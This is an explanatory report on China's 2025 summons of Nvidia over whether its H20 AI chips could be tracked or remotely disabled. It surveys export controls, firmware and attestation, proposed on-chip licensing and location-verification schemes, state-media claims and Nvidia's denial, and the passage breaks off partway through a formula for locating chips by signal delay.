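# Buyer distrust of vendor-controllable chips: China's 2025 questions about Nvidia's H20 and what followed

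## What it means to control a chip after it is sold

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet and data regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia to explain whether anyone could track its H20 chips or switch them off remotely. The regulator also cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia replied that its chips have no such "backdoors".

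The dispute was over whether the H20 is vendor-controllable, meaning that the seller, or a government acting through the seller, can observe, restrict or stop its use after the sale. Several mechanisms can make a chip vendor-controllable, ranging from those that only make it slower than it could have been to those that could halt a data centre.

### AI chips and export control

The chips concerned are graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that carry out many calculations at once. Consumer GPUs draw the images in video games. Data-centre GPUs have faster memory and extra circuitry for AI work, and companies link many of them together to train and run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer that might use more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. As of 2023, high-end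 AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced. Only a few firms can design or manufacture them, so a government can regulate them without affecting the rest of the electronics trade.

The United States treats these chips as dual-use goods, with both civilian and military applications, and has tightened its controls on sales to China since 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the stated aims are to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to counter Chinese policies that put commercial technology to military use.

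The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs US export controls. It keeps a Commerce Control List of goods and technology whose export may need a licence, and an Entity List of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. BIS reviews some licence applications case by case, with the outcome open, and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it normally refuses them. Some lawyers quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) regard that presumption as a ban in practice.

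An export licence is a legal permission and has no effect on how a chip runs. After export, BIS relies on paperwork, investigations and inspections, and it has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical mechanisms, points out that export controls assume it is possible to verify who is using a chip after the sale, but provide no way to do so. Most proposals for control inside the chip are meant to provide one.

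Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules. BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. BIS then restricted those too. In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a modified H100 with computing power reduced to below the new thresholds.

Nvidia could export the H20 to China without a licence until 9 April 2025, when the US government told the company that it would need one because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Five days later the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia disclosed both messages in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, and warned of charges of up to about $5.5 billion. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, Nvidia (2025) reported in its results for the quarter. The company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement,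 and could not ship another $2.5 billion.

US policy changed in July, when Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licences. The CAC summoned Nvidia after that assurance but before BIS approved sales in August, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. Throughout, the US government restricted only shipments. Its April licence requirement did not affect the H20s that Chinese companies already had.

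### Firmware and attestation

Control after the sale usually relies on security features that AI chips have for other reasons. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip or board and controls its hardware. The manufacturer signs each release with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature at startup and rejects firmware that fails the check. Rollback protection stores the lowest acceptable version number in memory that can only count upwards, so once an update raises that number, the owner cannot go back to an older release. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, concluded from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has both signature checks and rollback protection.

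These features protect the owner from an intruder who wants to plant altered firmware, but they also prevent a buyer who distrusts the manufacturer from installing its own firmware. The buyer can still decline to install an update on a chip it already has. Petrie, who wanted to add a licensing function to chips already in customers' hands, recognised that customers could refuse the update and suggested requiring it by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment on future purchases.

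Attestation is a statement that the chip signs with a secret key stored inside it. The statement identifies the chip and the firmware it runs. The manufacturer keeps a record of the matching public keys, so someone far away can confirm that the statement came from that particular chip. Attestation is of limited value to a buyer who cannot read the manufacturer's firmware, because it shows which version the chip runs but not what that version does.

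### Forms of control, from least to greatest reach

All the forms in the table except status reporting and location verification are enforceable limits, meaning the hardware or firmware itself imposes the restriction.

| Form | Who acts | What the buyer can see | What the buyer loses if someone misuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The manufacturer, once, before the sale | The chip's speed, which it can measure | Nothing more than it knew at purchase |
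| Status reporting | Software sends data; the seller or a government reads it | The contents, if it can inspect the software; otherwise only that data is leaving | Secrets about its work |
| Location verification | An outside party checks where the chip is | That a check took place, but not always how the checker judged the result | Secrecy about its sites; after a false result, perhaps future supplies |
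| Renewable licence | A regulator or seller issues the next licence, or withholds it | The terms and the remaining allowance | Use of the chip when the allowance runs out |
| Remote disabling | Whoever holds the key sends a command | Possibly nothing until it happens | Use of the chip at once, with all the work on it |

A fixed limit is also the easiest to check from outside. When BIS opened case-by-case review for the more powerful H200 in January 2026, it required a third-party laboratory in the United States to test that the chips stay within the permitted specifications. But regulators cannot change a fixed limit in response to events. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) raises this objection and proposes chips that run AI at full speed and slow down only when needed. Such chips need an adjustable limit, which anyone who holds the right key or controls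 the update channel can change after the sale. Buyers have some reason to worry about which kind they are getting, since a speed test may not show whether a cap is in the circuitry or the firmware.

Much status reporting is routine maintenance, but the data can reveal how a buyer uses its chips if it is sent outside the buyer's organisation. The H100 already counts arithmetic operations, memory accesses, traffic between chips and power use. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power draw and network traffic, although only where nobody was trying to disguise the work. A company might not want a supplier to know when it is training a model or on how many chips, and a military laboratory would want this even less.

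Location verification checks where a chip is, typically by timing its signed replies to servers at known sites. The check itself does not restrict the chip. Depending on who receives the result, it can lead to an inquiry, a refusal to ship more chips or, in a variant that Ansari calls region locking, the loss of some or all of the chip's functions. Errors mainly harm the owner. O'Gara and colleagues observe that a regulator could assume the worst when a slow reply leaves a chip's position uncertain, and they list false alarms among the unsolved problems. They also see a benefit for owners, who would have a cheap way to show that they still have their chips. That might spare some countries a wider export ban.

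A renewable licence goes further because the chip stops working by default. In Petrie's design, a form of offline licensing, the licence is a small file signed by a regulator. It identifies one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip checks the signature, the device number and the serial number, which must be higher than on any licence it has already used. It then adds the allowance to a meter, counts down as it works, and halts at zero until the owner supplies another file. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

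In this design, the owner can request a licence by email and load it by hand, so the regulator needs no connection to the chip. Cutting a data centre off from the internet therefore doesn't protect the buyer, because the regulator can shut the chip down by withholding a new licence. Ansari describes a milder RAND proposal, in which the chip drops to 1% of its performance when the licence expires. For most AI purposes, that would be hard to tell from a shutdown.

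Remote disabling, or a kill switch, lets someone other than the owner stop the chip whenever they choose. In published designs, it can be hard to distinguish from a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of small security blocks across a chip. According to Ansari, each would shut off a piece of essential circuitry when its authorisation lapsed, which makes this "off-switch" a licence in hardware. According to the proposal, flaws in the blocks could stop legitimate users, though ordinary engineering practice should keep that risk down. A full shutdown is also crude because it stops everything else running on the same system. Nvidia, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, compared a built-in kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

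These forms of control are at different stages of readiness. Ansari rates software-based location checks as near-term engineering, but says hardware off-switches and remote disablement still need research. Petrie was more optimistic about licences delivered by firmware. He guessed that a robust version would take about six months to develop, though he had no access to the details of any manufacturer's chip.

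A buyer has to trust the security of whoever holds these powers, as well as their intentions, because someone else could gain the powers and misuse them. Petrie warns that anyone who obtained the regulator's signing key could issue licences, and that anyone with the manufacturer's key could pass off altered firmware as genuine.

### Backdoors, vulnerabilities and disclosed functions

People on both sides of the H20 dispute used "backdoor" loosely, and the word covers at least three things that are worth keeping apart.

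A vulnerability is an accidental flaw, rather than one someone added to gain access. Nvidia's statement cites the standard examples, Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in widely used processors that researchers discovered and that governments and industry then worked to fix.

A backdoor is an undisclosed means of access or control that someone deliberately left in a product. China's Ministry of State Security described one ten days before the summons, in a general warning about foreign-made chips, devices and software. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) includes a translation of the ministry's example, in which a manufacturer sends a particular signal that turns on a device's camera or microphone, or makes it collect data and send it back. The example illustrates what a backdoor could do and is not a finding about the H20.

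A disclosed control function may be as powerful as a hidden one, but the buyer knows about it. With Intel On Demand, for example, customers buy a licence to unlock certain features of a chip they already own. The seller openly controls part of the product after the sale, under a contract.

These categories differ in intention and disclosure, and neither is visible in the hardware. An engineer who finds an undocumented command in a chip may be unable to tell whether someone forgot it or hid it. Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that a buyer will accept a control. A kill switch that Congress required by public law would not be a backdoor, but a foreign buyer might still refuse it. Nvidia's statement treats backdoors and kill switches as one evil and contrasts them with optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's remote-wipe feature. That distinction is reasonable, but it concerns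 who holds the control rather than intention or disclosure. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in opposing both backdoors and kill switches.

### Refusal, and who does the refusing

An enforceable limit applies only to the chips that carry it. If a buyer chooses a domestic chip instead, or keeps its older hardware, the limit does not restrict that buyer, and the seller's government gets none of the reports the chip would have sent. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that built-in controls could push customers towards suppliers who seem more neutral. It compares this to the second thoughts Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had about the American F-35 fighter. The comparison is suggestive at best, since cost was also among the reasons for those countries' doubts.

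Whether China's refusal to buy chips with a built-in limit counts as a failure depends on the limit's purpose. If the United States wants to keep advanced chips out of China, the refusal achieves that without enforcement, although it also gives Chinese chipmakers a customer. If the United States wants to sell chips while keeping some control over their use, the refusal defeats that aim. Smuggled chips are a partial exception, because a limit built into every chip of a given model would still apply to a black-market buyer who never agreed to it, unless that buyer could remove it.

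Buyers compare the limited chip with whatever else they can get. Petrie suggested that licensing might let manufacturers sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and those customers may have no other way to get an advanced chip. That argument weakens as other suppliers improve.

Buyers weigh the risks of a vendor-controllable chip differently, and governments sometimes decide for them. A private company might weigh a chip's price and speed against the chance of losing service. A state agency with secret work has more to fear from a chip that reports back, and may accept slower hardware to avoid it. A government may also discourage firms from using a chip even if they would have accepted the risk themselves. In August 2025 Chinese authorities were discouraging firms from using the H20, most strongly for government or national security work by state enterprises or private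 companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

A government must also consider a loss that no single firm faces, because one key holder might be able to stop chips at many companies on the same day. Ansari thinks this is the main obstacle to remote disabling, ahead of any engineering problem, because many states would not accept so much leverage in one place.

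## China's summons of Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025

The CAC's statement announcing the summons is four sentences long in Geopolitechs' English translation. In it, the CAC complains about Nvidia's chips in general, refers to the US Congress, attributes a claim to unnamed experts and makes a demand about the H20. Some press reports merged these into an accusation that the H20 has a backdoor, which goes further than the CAC did.

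### The regulator's statement

The CAC said that serious security problems in Nvidia's computing chips had recently come to light. It did not describe the problems or identify who had found them.

The CAC then noted that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and location" features on exported advanced chips. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced such a bill, the Chip Security Act, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster followed with a House version, as Reuters reported. Neither bill had made progress by the time of the summons. The CAC could also have cited the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which, unlike the bills, was already government policy. The plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" to keep chips out of countries of concern.

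In its most serious claim, the CAC said American AI experts had revealed that the technologies for "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" of Nvidia's chips were already mature. Ma and Wu (2025) use the same phrase, 技术已成熟 ("the technology has matured"), in *警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* ("Beware! There are many ways to install 'backdoors' in chips"), an article for the Chinese-language Global Times. The English version in Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) has the same meaning.

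Other accounts did not distinguish between a technology being mature and its being present in a particular product. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quoted a translation in which the experts had revealed that the chips "have location tracking". Caixin's *Nvidia Summoned by Beijing Over Security Risks* (2025) went further, reporting that the CAC had claimed the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies built into it. The Chinese wording leaves some room for these readings, since it links the technologies to Nvidia's chips. But the CAC did not mention the H20 in that part of its statement, or claim that anyone had found either function in an H20.

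The CAC did not name its experts. The closest match is an interview with Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Foster said the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and much of it was already built in to Nvidia's chips. Independent technical experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in the article that such tracking would show roughly which country a chip was in.

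Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Reuters described as technologically more complex than tracking. He was still asking chipmakers, "How would you actually implement this?" Later that month, his talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025) presented both location-proving circuitry and time-limited licences as proposals. If the CAC was relying on Foster and the experts in the Reuters article, it took a judgement they had made only about tracking and applied it to remote shutdown. It may have had other experts in mind.

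The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as grounds for the summons. Each has an article that lets the authorities summon a company when they have discovered significant risks, which may be why the CAC opened its statement by referring to serious security problems. None of the articles requires the authorities to publish what they discovered. The articles also cover different parties. The one in the Cybersecurity Law applies to the heads of "network operators". The one in the Personal Information Protection Law applies to companies that process personal data, which the authorities can also order to undergo an outside audit. The one in the Data Security Law applies to any relevant organisation or individual, and it seems to fit Nvidia best because Nvidia sells chips that other companies operate.

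The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risks from "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials. The CAC named both, which left open whether it suspected an accidental flaw or a deliberate act.

Under Chinese law, a summons (约谈, roughly "an arranged talk") is not normally a penalty. Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000) if the authorities found violations of this kind. That was trivial for Nvidia, which had just ordered another 300,000 H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times. The greater risk was that the summons would scare off buyers or lead to a formal security review by the CAC.

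### The case made in state media

The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" called on the company to produce "convincing security proofs", according to a Reuters report in InnovationAus, *Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. News organisations worldwide attributed the commentary to the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, whose commentaries can signal the leadership's views.

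The newspaper never printed the commentary. China Media Project pointed out that it appeared on the paper's commentary account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Its author, Meng Fanzhe, is an editor of the paper's commentary section. He also made a video version and signed off as "your Party newspaper commentary guy" rather than using the formal byline that the paper reserves for authoritative statements. David Bandurski, the project's director, interprets the tone of the piece as an attempt to make Nvidia squirm. Because the commentary appeared on WeChat rather than in print, it is weaker evidence of what China's leaders had concluded. The passages that Reuters and China Media Project quoted contain no technical evidence.

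On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published a more detailed case, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). It first explains how someone could build a shutdown function into an H20. A circuit in the chip's power management module could cut the power or push the voltage into an unstable range once a trigger condition was met, such as 500 hours of use. The startup firmware could also check the chip's location or authorisation and block it from running. The account added that such a function would cause no collateral damage elsewhere, because Nvidia sells the H20 almost exclusively to China.

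Yuyuan Tantian also quoted a security expert at Qianxin, a Chinese cybersecurity company, who said a hardware backdoor would be relatively easy to add during production but expensive. Software, alone or combined with hardware, would be more flexible. The suggested route was CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its GPUs. Users have to install updates to get its latest features, and an update could carry the instruction that activates a backdoor.

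All of this concerns what a manufacturer could do. Yuyuan Tantian did not report that anyone had found such a circuit in an H20 or caught an update carrying such an instruction. It relied on two American sources for its claim that the United States intended to use these methods.

Yuyuan Tantian described Foster's bill as requiring American companies to put "backdoors" in export-controlled chips for tracking and remote shutdown. Foster had told Reuters he wanted both functions. But the Chip Security Act focuses on location, and CSIS notes that the draft avoids language suggesting mandatory kill switches.

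The other was *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Yuyuan Tantian named the report and drew on it at length. The report sets out "on-chip governance", in which secure mechanisms on AI chips would help to enforce export rules or, later, international agreements.

Yuyuan Tantian was right that CNAS had described much of the functionality needed as already widely deployed, including on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple. But companies use the features CNAS cited for other purposes. Apple's chips keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and Google remotely checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centres. To control AI chips, CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, which would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or,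 where applicable, its licence had lapsed. It said that current chips had some but not all components of this design, and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make it secure enough.

CNAS also wrote that on-chip governance does not require secret monitoring or insecure "back doors", and recommended openly declared licences and checks instead. Yuyuan Tantian left that out and called the whole scheme a backdoor. It also presented the scheme as the US government's own design, when it was a think tank's advice to that government.

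CNAS had suggested giving chipmakers that added security features better access to export markets, for instance by relaxing the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. Yuyuan Tantian said that this proposal, combined with Washington's decision to allow H20 sales, raised serious concerns, implying that Nvidia might have agreed to a backdoor in exchange for its licences. Nvidia announced the H20 two months before the CNAS report appeared, however, which counts against the idea that the proposal shaped the hardware. The known condition of the approval was a share of the proceeds, rather than any security feature.

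Another CNAS suggestion, which Yuyuan Tantian did not single out, better supports the Chinese worry. As a short-term measure, CNAS proposed firmware updates that would put an early form of operating licence on exported AI chips in places with a high risk of smuggling. This would require no new circuit, so a buyer who read the proposal could reasonably conclude that a chip delivered without a shutdown function might acquire one later.

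Ma and Wu's Global Times article, published at about the same time, quoted Chinese specialists who were fairly open about the limits of their knowledge. Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, said most of the H20's design was secret and its key drivers and firmware were closed, so outsiders could not effectively verify Nvidia's denial in a short time. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, argued that American intelligence agencies might plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's knowledge. He said an agency had once done so by breaking into an American hard-drive company and altering its firmware. If that is possible, even an honest denial by Nvidia would not rule out a backdoor. But the same suspicion would apply to almost any American hardware, so it is no particular reason to single out the H20.

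One of the article's precedents is a hidden setting in the Intel Management Engine, a small separate processor that Intel builds into its chipsets. Researchers at a Russian security company found the setting in 2017. It turns the engine off, and Qianxin suggested that the US National Security Agency had asked for it. The precedent is odd because disabling a remote-management processor removes a possible means of control, but it does show that a manufacturer can ship an undocumented function for years before outsiders find it.

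Chinese objections to the H20 in these weeks went beyond security. Yuyuan Tantian complained that the chip had only about 20% of the H100's computing power and fell short of a Chinese energy-efficiency standard, and it concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it. American officials had said publicly that H20 sales would help to hold back Huawei, which makes the competing Ascend chips, and their statements had already soured opinion in China. China Daily's *US putting its old-generation chips on Chinese table* (2025) presented the summons as a sober response to American motives for allowing the sales. In its July warning, the Ministry of State Security had also advised people in key confidential posts to consider domestic chips and operating systems. Evidence that China wanted to protect its own chipmakers does not show that its fear of foreign control over imported chips was insincere,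 because a government can have both motives.

### Nvidia's denial and the argument about software

Nvidia first replied on the day of the summons, when a spokesperson said that its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", Tang reported. This left unclear whether a chip could report its location. In May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that it was impossible to find AI chips after their sale, which seems to conflict with Foster's claim that much of the tracking technology was already there. The two claims could both be true if the chips contained the parts for a location check but nobody had set one up.

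On 5 August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a broader denial covering backdoors, kill switches and spyware. He was answering American policymakers as well as Chinese regulators, and argued that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not" have such functions.

Reber argued mainly that a built-in kill switch would create a single point of failure. Hospitals, air-traffic systems and AI data centres all use Nvidia's GPUs, and anyone who gained control of the switch could disable the chips. Owners could not remove it, because it would be part of the hardware. As a warning, he cited the Clipper chip, a US government encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. He argued that good security relies on several layers of protection, independent validation and the prompt repair of flaws.

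Reber distinguished such switches from optional software, like a phone's remote-wipe feature. He considered Nvidia's own tools for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reports and patches acceptable because they work with the user's knowledge and consent.

This contrast combines several differences that do not always go together: whether a feature is hardware or software, compulsory or optional, secret or open, and controlled by the user or an outsider. For example, Google's remote checks on its own chips depend on hardware but serve the owner. The licence that CNAS proposed to deliver by firmware update would be software, but it would be meant to stop the owner from using the chip without permission.

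The difference between hardware and software matters for repairs, because a company can patch faulty software on a million chips but cannot rewire the chips. But the patching system also has a single point of failure, the key the manufacturer uses to sign its firmware. Reber could fairly answer that customers need patches but don't need a kill switch, and that they can decide when to install a patch. That choice is less useful to a customer who depends on the next update for new features or security fixes.

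Nvidia's Chinese critics were at least as suspicious of its software as of its hardware. Yuyuan Tantian pointed to CUDA updates. Zhou told Ma and Wu that GPU drivers are too complex and change too often for anyone to fully check every release. Zhou also said that a driver could use nearby Wi-Fi signals to work out where a machine is. They offered no example of Nvidia doing this. Still, Liu's point about closed drivers and firmware counts against Reber's earlier description of Nvidia's software as "open, transparent", because customers who agree to install a closed update cannot inspect it.

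The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, favours location checks based on signal timing, accurate to about 50 miles. A software update would be enough to add the function, and the group says the software would not be a backdoor because it would be transparent and under the owner's control. If owners could decline the check, Reber's argument would give little reason to object. But if the law made the check a condition of export, a foreign buyer could refuse it only by giving up the chip, even though the code could be identical. Reber's distinction is therefore most defensible when it is about whether the owner can refuse a function, and a manufacturer can remove that choice in software as well as in hardware.

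### The Micron review and the missing finding

Huang said on 22 August that Nvidia had "put to rest" the question of backdoors and that he hoped its response to the Chinese government would be sufficient, according to Fortune (2025). The case of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, showed what the CAC could do if it was not satisfied.

On 31 March 2023 the CAC opened a formal cybersecurity review of the products Micron sold in China. DigiChina (2023), a Stanford University project, translated the notice, which cites national security, the supply chain for critical infrastructure and two laws, and little else. The Cybersecurity Review Office, a unit of the CAC, runs such reviews. Normally an operator of critical information infrastructure (important networks and data systems in sectors such as telecoms, transport and finance) files for a review before buying a product that might affect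 national security, and the office assesses the product for that use. Government bodies can also start a review themselves, with approval from a senior Party commission. DigiChina thought something like this was the most likely explanation for a review of everything Micron sold.

Seven weeks later the CAC announced that Micron had failed the review. It said Micron's products had "serious network security risks", as translated in Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*, and operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying them. The US Commerce Department said the claims had "no basis in fact", according to Axios' *Chinese agency claims U.S. chipmaker Micron poses national security risk* (2023). The CAC did not elaborate on the risks, as AnandTech's *Micron Expects Impact as China Bans Its Products from 'Critical' Industries* noted, so outsiders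 could not judge which side was right.

A supplier can fail such a review even if its products have no backdoor or other technical flaw. Hong Yanqing, a Chinese law professor whose commentary DigiChina summarised, noted that the rules also cover the risk of "supply disruptions due to political, diplomatic, and trade factors". He thought frequent changes to American export rules explained why the CAC had chosen Micron. The H20 would have been easy to fault on that ground, because the US government had halted its sale for months in 2025.

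The restrictions on Micron applied only to critical infrastructure, but Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese companies became wary of Micron. Global Times' *Micron fails cybersecurity review in China, meaning its products could be banned* (2023) quoted Zuo Xiaodong, of the China Information Security Research Institute, as saying that customers outside the ban might also lose confidence. In October 2025, Reuters' *Micron to exit server chips business in China after ban* (2025) reported that the company would stop supplying server chips to data centres in China because that business had never recovered. Micron had largely missed a boom in Chinese data-centre building that benefited its South Korean and Chinese competitors. Micron kept its Chinese customers in the car and phone industries.

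The CAC did not mention a cybersecurity review when it summoned Nvidia, and Reuters found in October 2025 that no regulatory action had followed from the security accusations. In September 2025, a separate agency, the State Administration for Market Regulation, found after a preliminary investigation that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025).

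As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the summons, the CAC is not known to have published a finding on the H20. It has neither announced a backdoor nor publicly cleared the chip. It may have found nothing, kept a finding secret, or lost interest once the summons had made buyers cautious. Chinese authorities acted on purchases without waiting for a finding. The notices against the H20 that Bloomberg Government reported had gone out within two weeks of the summons.

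## What the H20 could report or be made to do, and what a buyer could check

Nvidia has not published a full technical description of the H20. But the chip belongs to Hopper, the same generation of Nvidia GPUs as the H100, which outside researchers have studied in some detail. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) lists signed startup firmware and remote attestation as features of the whole series. The H20 very probably has them too, although nobody has published tests showing that Nvidia configured them the same way on the chips it sent to China.

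The most detailed outside study, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), examines the H100's "confidential computing" mode, which encrypts a customer's work so that the company running the server cannot read it. Nvidia does not document what many of the parts do, so the researchers worked it out by intercepting messages between Nvidia's software and the GPU and comparing them with Nvidia's patents.

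### What a Hopper chip contains

Besides its main computing units, a Hopper GPU has several small processors that start and manage it. The Foundation Security Processor starts first, then verifies Nvidia's signature on the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which sets up the GPU and allocates its resources. On some boards, a separate security chip also checks the Foundation Security Processor's own firmware. Another of the GPU's processors, SEC2, handles much of the cryptography for confidential computing.

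Nvidia normally includes the GPU System Processor's firmware in its driver, the software through which the operating system uses the GPU. The driver loads the firmware onto the chip at startup. Installing a new driver can therefore change the code that manages the chip, so a cautious buyer has as much reason to examine driver updates as firmware updates. A buyer who keeps an old driver also keeps the old firmware.

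Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture, and nobody can rewrite it. The chip combines this key with cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware to derive another key, which it uses to sign its attestation reports.

The customer's software runs the attestation check. It collects five certificates that link the GPU's key to Nvidia, and substitutes its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks an Nvidia server to see whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. If not, it requests the signed report, which contains 64 records with fingerprints of components such as firmware and settings. It compares these fingerprints with an approved list from another Nvidia service. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start confidential work.

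In this exchange, a query about one GPU's certificate could show Nvidia that the GPU is in use, along with the internet address of whoever sent the query. Nvidia could also revoke the certificate, which would make the GPU fail the check. Revocation would not act as a kill switch, because the check runs in the customer's software and a GPU can do ordinary work without it. Attestation also depends on how the operator has set up the server. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), it requires a main processor with a secure environment of its own.

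Operators of large data centres need to know when a GPU is overheating, drawing too much power or making memory errors, and Nvidia provides monitoring software that collects this data. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, arguing for location checks, points out that chips already send out temperature and power data. In normal use this data goes to the operator, and sending it to Nvidia would require an outside connection and software to transmit it.

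The server housing the GPU can also be controlled through its baseboard management controller, a small computer on the main circuit board, usually with a separate network connection. Administrators use it to monitor the machine, update firmware or cut the power, even when the main processors are off. Gu and colleagues list it as one way someone in control of a server could interfere with a GPU's settings. This controller is the most obvious way to shut down an H20 remotely, and it normally belongs to the operator. An intruder who took it over could stop the GPUs without any secret function in Nvidia's chip.

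Confidential computing would not prevent that, because it protects the secrecy and integrity of data but does not guarantee that the machine will stay available. It also does very little for a buyer who distrusts Nvidia, because Nvidia signs the firmware, issues the certificates and supplies the list of approved fingerprints.

One of the team's experiments shows how much of the chip remains unexplained. Software controls a GPU partly through registers, which are small numbered storage locations, and Nvidia has not published what most of them do. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read an H100's entire 16-megabyte register space, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. In normal mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and most of the rest returned errors. In confidential mode, a firewall made 99.78% of the reads return zero, but 1,042 locations still returned something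 else. The researchers could not establish what all of these were for and urged Nvidia to explain them. Undocumented registers are common in commercial chips and are not evidence of a backdoor, but they limit what even a skilled outsider can rule out.

### What tracking or shutdown would still require

| Capability | What researchers or Nvidia have documented | What else it would need | What nobody has shown |
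|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a particular GPU | A unique key and signed attestation | A network path and software on the server that requests the report | Nvidia secretly using attestation to follow H20s |
| Reporting the GPU's condition | Sensors, counters and monitoring software | Software that sends the readings outside the buyer's network | Hidden reporting from H20s to Nvidia |
| Revealing its location | The ability to sign a reply | Servers at known places, a network path and new software or firmware | A working location function in the H20s sold before the summons |
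| Stopping on an outsider's order | Power and reset controls for the operator | Firmware that obeys the outsider, and a command, timer or expiring licence to trigger it | Any such function in an H20 |

A GPU has no internet connection of its own. Its messages must pass through other parts of the server, such as the driver, the network card or the management controller, and the operator can block or watch all of these. A disclosed tracking system therefore needs the operator's cooperation. For a secret one to work, the operator would have to install the code unknowingly, perhaps in a routine driver update, and then not notice the traffic.

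Tracking is much closer to existing practice than shutdown. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that tracking would need only a firmware update from Nvidia, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Petrie, who once worked on firmware at Intel, told the magazine he did not think it would be much work. Nvidia has acknowledged that sending limited data on location and system configuration is technically feasible. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia later developed an optional tracking product that, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, uses the chips' confidential computing features.

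The public record on remote shutdown consists mainly of proposals. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, treats remote locking as something regulators might do in future, once chips have suitable mechanisms. Nvidia could in principle sign firmware that stops the chip from working, but operators would have to install it.

Operators might also be able to undo such an update. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough for enforcement and that regulators could need new chips. This would make it harder for a government to restrict Hopper chips already in use, which might somewhat reassure their owners.

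The documented features make open tracking plausible and show how shutdown could be added, but they don't rule out a secret function that Nvidia or a manufacturer built in from the start. Such a function would not need an update, and if an internal timer triggered it, it would not need a network connection either.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

The usual proposal for finding a chip relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took. This gives an upper limit on the chip's distance:

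distance ≤ v × (RTT − processing time) / 2

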